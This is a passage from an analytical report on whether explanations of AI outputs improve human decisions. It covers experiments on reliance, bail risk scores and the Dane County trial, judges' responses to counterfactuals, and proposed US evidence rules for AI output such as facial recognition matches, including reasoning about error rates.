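All this assumes that people look at the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident, in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, that they often do not. Their 283 participants predicted which university students would drop out, saw a model's suggestion, and then made a final choice. To catch inattentive participants, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one of the explanations. Of the participants who received it, 87% missed it.

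The researchers first thought these people had not taken the task seriously, but participants who decided within seconds were about as accurate as those who took longer. In the case with the hidden instruction, the model had agreed with everyone's first answer, so nobody had much reason to read on. Across all the cases, people took about half as long over the final choice when the model agreed with them. This saves time, but it means an explanation is unlikely to help someone who has made the same mistake as the model.

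When the model disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the model's 73%. Text explanations were especially persuasive to people with no previous experience of AI, who switched almost as often when the model was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). This comparison is only suggestive, because the groups that saw text or bar charts took part in a later round with a different model, and the researchers had originally planned to study something else.

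Officials may not read more carefully just because more depends on their decisions. The maze bonus suggests they would, but Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found evidence against it. His 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. A model advised them, without explanations, and was right in 28 of the 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was life-threatening and that mistakes could cost them a £4.50 bonus. He told the other group that it was mild and that they could lose £1.50. The high-stakes group took longer and accepted more of the wrong advice. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first diagnosis, the typical participant kept the correct diagnosis 42% of the time at low stakes and 33% at high stakes, though that particular difference fell just short of statistical significance.

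The two results may be compatible. Participants in the maze study could use their extra effort to trace a route and check for certain whether the advice was wrong. Johnson's participants could not check the advice this way, and he suggests that people under pressure and unsure of their own judgment may defer to the model. But his study was small, and both groups rated the task as equally important, so the stakes may not have felt very different to them.

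Results in this field are typically mixed. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which a change to the system, such as adding explanations, improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse, and six in which it had no clear effect.

### A fairness chart for parole decisions

Explanations might also make people fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole based on profiles adapted from the COMPAS data. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a model's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the model was and against whom. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time.

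Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. But the average difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points for decisions made alone, 17 with advice, and 11 with the chart. The researchers concluded that the chart had made people fairer.

Chance is a more likely explanation. A participant who judges both groups equally well will still often get, say, three out of four right for one group and two out of four for the other. These chance gaps shrink as the series gets longer. Someone who is right 60% of the time for both groups will show an average gap of about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps follow the same pattern. The researchers say a simulation they ran beforehand ruled this problem out, but the match is too close to ignore. Giving every participant the same number of decisions in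 each condition would settle whether chance is the cause.

They also reported that 45% of parole denials were correct without the model and 63% with the chart, but this increase is hard to interpret because overall accuracy did not change. Their finding that participants often misread the chart is more useful to anyone designing one. After a short instructional video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time.

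### Accepting an unfavourable ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Much of the effect on trust seemed to come from participants' feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

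This acceptance is a benefit if the ruling was right. The loser avoids the cost of a hopeless appeal, and feeling respected by a court has some value in itself. But courts also find their mistakes through appeals. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, ten of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. Five of the wrong rulings would then reach a higher court. If an explanation makes everyone a fifth less likely to appeal, only four would reach it. A good explanation would discourage the 90 who rightly lost from appealing and show the other ten what to challenge.

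The reported results do not separate right rulings from wrong ones, so they cannot show which of these happened. They also rely on what people said they would do in an imaginary case. A better experiment would put a mistake into some of the rulings, as the maze study did with its routes, and test whether the explanation made the losers in those cases more likely to appeal. Until someone runs that experiment, a court should not take a fall in appeals as proof that its explanations work.

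### From online participants to officials

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Participants in the experiments above mostly worked alone for less than an hour, for a few dollars or pounds, and their wrong answers sent nobody to prison. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's performance on simplified stand-in tasks did not predict their performance on the real decision. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for officials.

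The reasons behind these results may carry over to officials better than the results themselves. An official with a heavy caseload also has to decide whether checking is worth the effort, and may skim an explanation that supports what she already thinks. Officials lack the feedback that some participants had. In the experiment with reviews and logic questions, people found out after every answer whether they had been right, but a parole board never learns what a prisoner would have done if it had released him. Courts, however, have opposing lawyers, who are paid to find flaws in an explanation. Experiments with judges and lawyers are needed to test whether legal training itself helps.

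Jurors resemble the participants most closely, since they are members of the public too. But they hear cross-examination, decide one case instead of fifty and discuss it with each other. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants that the price estimates came from a human expert, and these participants followed the estimates about as closely as others followed the black-box model's. This offers some reassurance that jurors will not defer to a machine simply because it is a machine.

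Regulators decide whether a whole system may be sold, while the participants in these experiments judged only individual cases. But a developer may tell a regulator that a system is safe because it explains itself and a human makes the final decision. The regulator can ask for an experiment that tests this claim with the people who will use the system, including on cases where its advice is wrong. The experiment should measure overreliance and underreliance separately, and compare advice that comes with an explanation to advice alone.

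## How judges and lawyers respond to explanations

Few researchers have observed how people with legal training use explanations of AI systems. The two most detailed studies involved eight judges and a handful of legal experts. These groups are too small to show how common a reaction is, but the participants explained their thinking, which large experiments rarely record. Two much larger trials measured how seeing a risk score changes judges' decisions, but did not test the effect of adding an explanation.

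### A risk score for bail decisions

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial, and on what conditions. In dozens of jurisdictions, the judge receives the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points table that the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current case and criminal record, such as earlier failures to appear in court. It does not use race or sex. The points produce one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag if the risk of a violent offence is high.

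A second table turns the scores into a recommendation, which can range from release without conditions to home detention. Local officials decide which scores lead to which recommendation, so the same scores can produce different advice in different counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the printout, which lists the scores, the nine inputs, the events in the defendant's record behind those inputs, and the recommendation. The judge can see what went into the score, but not which facts were decisive. The judge can reject the recommendation.

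### Eight judges and a list of hypothetical changes

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactual explanations would fill this gap, in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* They recruited eight sitting judges from two states. All eight already used the PSA, and they had been judges for an average of 16.4 years. In video calls of about an hour, the judges thought aloud as they worked through invented cases based on real ones from an Iowa county.

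For each case, the judge saw the charge, the defendant's record, the scores and a recommendation from A (least restrictive) to F, and made a decision. Two boxes of counterfactuals then appeared. One listed single changes to the record that would have made the recommendation less restrictive, such as one fewer missed court date, and the other listed changes that would have made it more restrictive, such as a pending charge. The judge could then revise the decision.

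The researchers hoped the explanation would help the judges decide how far to trust the recommendation. A judge who learned that the recommendation depended on one old conviction might ask what the conviction was for.

All eight judges at first took the hypothetical changes as real. One thought the defendant now had one missed court date instead of two. Another was "at an impasse", because the record could not have become both better and worse. When a box listed a pending charge, judges wanted to know what the charge was, although any pending charge would have changed the recommendation in the same way. In a real hearing, a judge who made this mistake might detain someone because of a conviction the person doesn't have.

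Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the changes, and some reversed the revisions they had just made. For the last four judges, the researchers added a live presentation with examples of how to use a counterfactual, then asked the judges to explain the idea back to them. Nearly all explained it well, but they still ignored the counterfactuals when deciding the cases.

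The design may have contributed to the confusion. People who have just made a decision might assume that something has changed when they are shown a new list of facts and asked the same question again. The judges may also have learned little from many of the counterfactuals, because any points table with six possible recommendations has cut-offs, and some defendants will always be one missed court date away from the next level.

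One judge would want to ask somebody about "the underlying math" if a counterfactual showed that a single change moved the recommendation from a monthly phone call to home detention. The judge could also imagine using counterfactuals in a live hearing. If a lawyer explained that a client had missed court two years ago but had since gone through treatment, the judge could check what the PSA would recommend without the missed court date. This would require a tool that answers the judge's own questions, and Yacoby and colleagues suggest testing one.

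### Two kinds of "what if"

Yacoby and colleagues think legal training caused the difficulty. Judges often reason about hypotheticals, but usually ones in which somebody acted differently. In a negligence case, for example, they ask whether the victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had taken reasonable care. The PSA counterfactuals changed the defendant's criminal history, which the defendant could no longer alter, to show how the model behaved. Judges had to decide about the actual defendant and saw no reason to consider a hypothetical one.

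This is plausible, but another of the researchers' examples suggests that the kind of case matters too. In employment discrimination cases, courts ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the employee had been of another race or sex. This question changes a fact about the person to test the decision-maker, as a counterfactual explanation does. It makes sense to judges because the manager's decision is on trial, whereas in a bail hearing the court is judging the defendant's situation, not the PSA. The same judges might therefore find counterfactuals useful when a refused applicant sues a bank over its model, though the researchers did not test this.

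### Legal experts on a refused loan

A second study, *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to this idea. The researchers approached about thirty experts on EU data protection law, received nine usable questionnaires, and held six interviews of about half an hour. Participants played a bank's in-house legal adviser after a model had refused a customer a loan. They judged whether an explanation would let the customer understand the refusal, check that it was lawful, and contest it.

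Everyone saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, a table of altered applications that the bank would have approved, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome.

The chart for the whole model, which ranked the inputs across all customers, did worst. Participants wanted to know about the particular customer, and one said it did not seem possible to build a coherent argument on the chart. Opinions of the customer's own SHAP chart ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and some participants would have preferred plain text. Most bank customers will struggle with such a chart if specialists do.

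Participants found clearer uses for the counterfactual table. A customer could check that the bank had entered the data correctly, and see what to improve before applying again. A small majority thought the table was good enough for contesting the refusal. But most thought it inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair, and one participant said it did not help in assessing the risk of discrimination.

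The experts also missed several pieces of information:

- how much each factor counted towards the result
- the customer's final risk percentage
- what data the engineers had used to train the model
- how the program had chosen its counterfactuals
- why the bank was entitled to use these factors at all

A program could supply the first four, but the last requires a legal argument, which is also what Górski wants lenders to add. A lawyer who reviews a refusal looks for a rule, the facts that make it apply to this customer, and a reason the rule is permissible. A SHAP chart gives some of the facts and a number for each, but no rule that would also apply to other customers.

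The researchers also varied whether the model had been right. In one case the customer was a bad risk, and in the other the model had made a mistake. The experts' answers barely differed between the two cases. One said that what mattered was how the model worked, whatever the result. This is a reasonable view for a lawyer, since both customers have the same right to reasons, but it means a legal expert's approval is weak evidence that an explanation helps anyone spot a wrong decision.

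### Contesting a decision without understanding it

One participant wrote that customers could contest the refusal "even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would know where to inquire further. An interviewee said that a lawyer's main concern would be an efficient procedure, whether or not anybody could understand the rules. State and colleagues disagree. They think customers can contest a decision only if they understand how the model works and why it reached that result.

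Who is right depends on what the customer is objecting to. A customer who has never defaulted can dispute a past default shown on the chart without knowing what a Shapley value is, but one who did default needs to know more about the model to dispute how much weight it gave the default. Even the first objection only helps if someone at the bank has to correct the record and decide again. An explanation that only shows customers where to look is therefore much more useful when there is a good appeals procedure.

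The study has other limits besides its size. The researchers found participants through their own professional network, and most were academics. They acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. They also told participants to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, an assumption that a lawyer acting for the customer would not make. No customers took part, so the experts could only estimate what an average customer would understand.

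### Facts that the model never received

In the bail study, several judges said they cared more about the charge and the defendant's record than about the scores. One never looked at the recommendations in court and thought the PSA was useless for domestic violence cases. But another accepted the recommendation when the scores were very low or very high, and a third usually followed it when the difference was small, for consistency. A fourth believed judges had been asked to follow it, though their trainers had only warned that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed its recommendations.

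Judges' accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence of how they decide cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a study of US trademark cases in which federal courts claimed to weigh up to thirteen factors but appeared to use two.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 22,361 bail decisions from Harris County, Texas, to look for short decision trees that reproduced the rulings of each of 21 magistrates. Excluding the cases that no good tree could predict, small trees matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's rulings. But the magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting refusal would also have done well. A tree can also match a magistrate's rulings without using the same factors, as Rudin, a co-author, has argued about models that imitate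 COMPAS.

Each magistrate made some decisions that no good tree could predict, between 2% and 33% of their total. The researchers read the records for a sample of these cases and traced every one to a data error, out-of-county charges missing from the dataset, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but no clerk had coded. An explanation computed from the same data cannot reveal any of these causes.

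This is a good reason for judges to focus on the person in front of them, because they can add most where they have information that the model lacks. It also suggests that the printout would be more useful if it listed what the score leaves out, such as the seriousness of a pending charge.

But personal attention does not guarantee a better decision. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom beat the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address predicted little. Individual judgment also makes outcomes less equal. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, magistrates ruled consistently with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed with each other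 only about 55% of the time.

### What the score changes in real hearings

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in real bail hearings from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. *Man and machine* calls this the first randomised field trial of an AI risk assessment's effect on judicial decisions. The court commissioner and the lawyers received the standard printout in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. Nobody received any further explanation, so the trial shows the effect of the score alone.

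At one hearing in May 2018, the defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. According to the Associated Press (2019), the commissioner said "I think it's a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation to release him without cash bail. PBS Wisconsin reported that the man came to court two months later with no new offences, but broke his promise to the court that October. A single case cannot show whether the score improves decisions.

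In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They worked out what the PSA recommended in every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it.

| Share of cases | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioner's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail although the PSA recommended release without it | 9.4% | 7.4% |
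| Release without cash bail although the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |

The commissioner's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the commissioner had not seen them, and showing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The right-hand column therefore doesn't mean that the commissioner followed the PSA three times out of four.

The commissioner's decisions did not become more accurate. Following the PSA alone would have been worse, mainly because more people who would have stayed out of trouble would have had to post cash bail. *Man and machine* takes the commissioner's frequent disagreements with the PSA as a sign that judges do not rely on such scores too much. That seems fair for this trial, but frequent disagreement does not show appropriate reliance, because seeing the score did not clearly help the commissioner reject the right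 recommendations.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, commissioners released 58% without cash bail when they had no score and 45% when they had one. Yet across all hearings, the rate of new criminal activity was almost the same, at 27% without the PSA and 28% with it. The researchers also found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

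They suggest this is likely because the PSA was poor at telling high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, and because bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of them.

Both reasons also limit what an explanation could have achieved. If people with high and low scores miss court about equally often, the commissioner mainly needs to know that. A simple chart of missed court dates at each score would show it, but a counterfactual would not. Validation evidence would have been more useful here than any account of how the PSA had scored a particular defendant.

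The second reason points to a problem with risk scores in general. Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know what difference bail would make, while a risk score only estimates what would happen without it. With or without bail, some defendants will stay out of trouble and others will be rearrested. Among the rest, bail would prevent some from committing a new offence and make things worse for others. A judge can't work out whom to bail from a score that ignores these differences, however well somebody explains it.

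Imai and colleagues report a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without hearing from the defendant or any lawyers. Without the score, judges required cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases. With the score, they did so in 46.1%. In Dane County, when judges disagreed with the PSA, they were usually more lenient than it was. A legislature therefore cannot assume that a score that makes judges more lenient in one place will do the same elsewhere.

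A trial's design can also affect its result. In Dane County, the same commissioner decided cases with and without the PSA, and may have applied patterns learned from it to the cases without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the county's data to simulate how the measured effect changes when researchers spread the same cases across more judges.

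The county stopped randomizing before the results were out. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The final report came out four years later.

### Jurors, regulators and auditors

Jurors usually learn about a model's output from an expert witness. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and VanderPlas (2024) gave mock jurors written testimony in which a bullet was the only evidence linking the defendant to the crime. In some versions, the expert witness also used an algorithm that scores how well the marks on two bullets match. The researchers examined how the algorithm and supporting pictures affected jurors' understanding and their view of the expert's credibility.

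In one version, the score for how similar the two bullets were was 0.34, and the witness called the result inconclusive. A juror could easily mistake this score for a 34% chance that the same gun had fired both bullets. To find out how often bullets from the same gun get such a score, somebody has to test the algorithm on bullets of known origin.

People can find a machine useful and still want a human to hear their case. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites a survey in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. In a separate experiment, participants thought a human judge's procedure was fairer than a robot judge's. Neither finding shows whether jurors can tell when a machine is wrong.

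There is even less evidence on regulators and auditors. Evite and colleagues included the perspective of risk and compliance staff in their study of finance professionals, but they looked at how easy people find a model's outputs and reasoning to understand and did not test whether staff can find a flaw. In experiments, laypeople have rated explanations as helpful even when the explanations did not improve their decisions, and compliance staff could make the same mistake.

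*TRACE* (2026) argues that auditors need different information. It expects them to ask what percentage of a system's decisions the company can explain to the required standard, whether that percentage is rising or falling, and whether the explained decisions include the riskiest ones, such as loan refusals. SHAP and LIME cannot answer these questions because they do not track a whole system over time. Even good answers would not establish whether the system is lawful, because a bank could attach a SHAP chart to every loan refusal, report each month that it can explain 100% of them, and still discriminate.

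## How courts test AI output offered as evidence

Suppose a camera films a man robbing a bank. A detective runs a still from the video through face recognition software, which compares it with 100,000 booking photographs and ranks one person first. Prosecutors charge that person in a US federal court and want the jury to see the match.

Facial recognition software uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers. It then compares two lists, gives the pair a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The developer can describe these steps but usually can't say what most of the numbers represent, so nobody can explain both briefly and completely why a defendant scored higher than everyone else. The judge can get evidence of how often such matches are wrong, but rule-makers in the United States disagree about when that evidence is enough.

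### From the software to the jury

The defence can challenge the match only if it knows about it. If the prosecution plans to call an expert, federal procedure entitles the defendant, on request, to a statement of the expert's opinions and the reasons for them.

Prosecutors might not offer a face recognition match as evidence at trial. Police often use the software only to find a suspect, and then show his photograph to a witness. If a bank teller identifies him as the robber, the jury may hear only about her identification, and no judge tests the software because its output is not in evidence. But the software flagged him because he looks like the robber, and the teller may pick him for the same reason even if he is innocent, so her identification is weaker confirmation than it seems.

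If prosecutors do offer the match through an expert, the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The prosecution must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the expert has applied them reliably to this case

The test goes back to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning sickness drug for birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method themselves instead of asking only whether most scientists accept it. It suggested five questions, none of them decisive on its own: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

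A vendor may be able to show that its method works in general without showing that it worked in the case at hand. Suppose its software made very few mistakes in a large public test on passport-style portraits, but the robber's picture shows a blurred face under a cap, seen from above. The prosecution still has to show that the software works on pictures like that and that the detective used it properly. An expert who cites only the portrait test has not met the fourth requirement.

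Many courts used to leave gaps of this kind to the jury. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that courts and lawyers had treated the requirements of Rule 702 as matters for the jury to weigh, so a 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule.

Once the judge admits the match, the defence lawyer can cross-examine the expert about whether the detective cropped or brightened the still, how many other people the software listed, and who set the threshold. The software itself can't be cross-examined, so if the jury sees its output without an expert, the committee suggests that the defence could challenge it with reports, data, its own expert or the software's inconsistent results. For example, the defence could ask for a search with another frame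 from the same video. If a different person comes first, the jury has a reason to doubt the match. This comparison only works if the police kept the still, the settings and the software version, and the committee wants judges to ask about such records.

The committee also wants judges to consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, and that they should not assume it is reliable simply because a machine produced it. This warning is true but vague. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the warning that helped people described what was odd about the particular apartment. A judge could similarly tell jurors how many innocent people a search of this size would be expected to return. Researchers could test both the general and the specific warning on mock jurors.

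### The gap that Rule 707 would close

All this assumes that an expert testifies. Prosecutors might instead call the technician who typed in the query and printed the result, but who does not know how the software works. Or they might offer the printout with a written certificate under Rule 902(13), which authenticates it as the product of a particular electronic process but does not establish that the result is correct. Furman reports that Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses, does not clearly apply in either situation.

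Another rule, 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". The judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that it does, not whether the process is in fact reliable. A law professor's call to abolish the rule prompted *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on how federal courts have used the rule since 2020.

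In Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, Daniel Capra, the law professor who assists the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, said the basic idea of a new rule was that machine output should be subject to a *Daubert* test if the same conclusion from a human witness would be. The committee took up a draft in May 2025 as proposed Rule 707 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). It would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, except for the output of "simple scientific instruments". The parent committee voted in June to publish the draft for comment, with only the Justice Department voting against, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025).

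Lawyers disagreed about whether the problem exists. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reported scepticism at a January hearing. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for the hearing, one witness called the committee's examples improbable because it would be risky for a party to offer such technical evidence without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already do this, especially in criminal cases.

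The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, supported the rule's aim but predicted that the draft text would encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that sets conditions for doing without an expert also implies that lawyers may do without one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this". Roth's point is stronger where judges now admit such printouts without testing them. Where judges already insist on an expert, the 2025 draft could have lowered the standard, which strengthens the Foundation's point.

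Most commenters also thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted the party offering the evidence to give notice, and some wanted separate requirements for AI. The committee saw a drawback in separate requirements, because the same face match would then have to pass one test if it was offered with an expert and a different test if it was offered without one.

### The redraft and the delay

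The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft keeps the four requirements but covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and requires reasonable notice to the other side. Under the draft, the party offering the evidence must also ordinarily provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". The judge may rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

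This largely answers the Foundation's objection. But the expert has to satisfy only the judge, usually before the trial, and the committee accepts that the party could then present the match to the jury without an expert. The jurors would not see anyone cross-examine the person who vouched for the software. The rule would protect defendants better if that expert also had to be available at trial.

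The new definition is still broad, covering any machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". A computerised version of the Public Safety Assessment, the points table for bail decisions, would arguably qualify, although anyone can check its sums by hand.

The committee did not send the redraft out for comment. It decided to ask technology experts and lawyers about it in the autumn and to consider then whether any rule was necessary. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) called this a dramatic delay. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published in August, included two other evidence rules but not Rule 707.

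The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. For a symposium that month, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and their defence lawyers, prepared questions about whether the rule was needed and how to make it workable (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). In the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI.

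Rule 707 is still a draft. A rule sent out for comment in summer 2026 could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. Rule 707 missed that schedule, so it is unlikely to apply before December 2029, even if the committee revives it. Until then, a judge who is offered a face match without an expert has to apply the existing rules. The committee is separately considering how to handle possible deepfake videos, which raise a question of authenticity.

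Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed another way to close the gap, by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. His abstract, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit. If the officer repeated what another person had told him, the hearsay rule would normally keep it out. Under Bellin's proposal, some AI statements would still be admitted through the rule's many exceptions.

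The committee thinks the present hearsay rule probably does not apply. The usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can do that with software. Bellin's proposal seems well suited to a witness who repeats a chatbot's opinion, because it would exclude the opinion unless the party found an exception. It seems less useful for the face match, because the judge would still need to know how often the software is wrong, and Rule 702 already requires judges to ask that.

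### Explanation or proof of accuracy

The redraft's most important choice is in the accompanying note, where the committee says that if a process "cannot be explained", the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by showing, through an expert, how the developer trained the system and that it has a low error rate, for instance in validation studies. The earlier version, described in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), did not expressly require the party to use an expert.

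The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as an explanation. The expert in the bank robbery could describe how the software turns faces into numbers, compares them and applies a threshold. If that is enough, almost any vendor can satisfy the rule with a few slides, which would be the same for an accurate product and an inaccurate one. If the judge instead wants a complete account of why this defendant got the highest score, no expert can supply it, and the court would have to exclude results from even very accurate software unless the cure applied.

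The note also gives a misleading reason why some systems are hard to explain: "the machine has developed the ability to program itself". The weights of a face recognition network normally stay fixed when police use it, but its size still makes it hard to explain. A judge who took the note literally might think the problem does not arise with software that no longer changes.

Test results are a better ground for admitting a facial recognition match than a SHAP chart or a picture of the facial regions that raised the score. The jury needs to know how often such matches are wrong, and the chart and picture don't show that. Courts also accept witnesses, such as a bank teller, who cannot explain how they recognise a face. Nobody has measured the teller's error rate either, though the jury can watch her answer questions.

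An account of how the system works still helps the judge decide whether the tests were relevant. Suppose the developer trained and tested the network on photographs that always showed a given person in front of the same wall. The network might have learned to match walls rather than people. It would then make few errors in the test but many on bank videos, and an expert who knew about the training data could point this out. The committee tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether the tests were done in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

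Its approach is therefore sensible overall, but the note does not define a "low rate of error". *Daubert* sets no maximum either, so the judge has to decide what counts as low, and error rates are easy to misjudge.

### How low is a low error rate?

Suppose the expert reports a test in which the software compared 300 pairs of pictures of different people and made no false matches. That result still leaves open a true error rate of up to about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of getting through 300 independent comparisons without an error would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, which statisticians commonly treat as the borderline. After an error-free test, dividing three by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately.

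The trials also have to be independent. A test on 30 people with ten pictures each contains less information than a test on 300 people, because a network that correctly identifies someone in one picture will probably do so in the other nine.

Whether 1% is low depends on how the police used the software. In a search, the software compares an image with every photograph in the database, and each comparison can produce a false match. If it makes one false match per 1,000 comparisons, searching 100,000 photographs will produce about 100 false matches.

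| False match rate | Error-free trials needed to rule out a higher rate | False matches expected among 100,000 photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 1 |

At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the search returns about 100 innocent people. If the robber is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 101 matches. Otherwise, every match is innocent. The person at the top of the list is more likely to be the robber than the person at the bottom, but the false match rate doesn't show how much more likely. To measure that, the expert needs a test that counts how often the top candidate is the right person in searches of similar databases with similar pictures. The test must include searches for people who are not in the database, because otherwise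 every search would have a correct match to find.

The same rate means something different if the police already had a suspect. Suppose they stopped the defendant near the bank with marked banknotes in his bag, and only then compared his face with the video. The software made one comparison, and had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of declaring a match if he was innocent. The match therefore strongly supports the other evidence. An expert could truthfully tell the jury in either case that the software makes a false match "once in a thousand comparisons", so the judge should first find out whether the police started with the software or with the suspect.

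Even in the second case, the figure alone does not give the chance that the defendant is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence, such as how many other people could have had the banknotes.

The software can also miss the robber. A higher threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. A vendor who quotes a very low false match rate may have measured it at a higher threshold than the detective used, and the figure would then not apply to the case.

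### Access to the software

The defence needs information to raise these points, and much of it belongs to a company that is not a party to the case. Two New Jersey appeals court decisions show what defendants have asked for. Both applied state law, so they do not bind federal judges.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case, the prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The defendant asked for its source code. The developer, Cybergenetics, considered the roughly 170,000 lines of code a trade secret, and the prosecution argued that published validation studies were enough. The appeals court granted the defence access under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may do with it. The court doubted that anyone could establish, without independent scrutiny of the code, that the program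 carried out its statistical method correctly.

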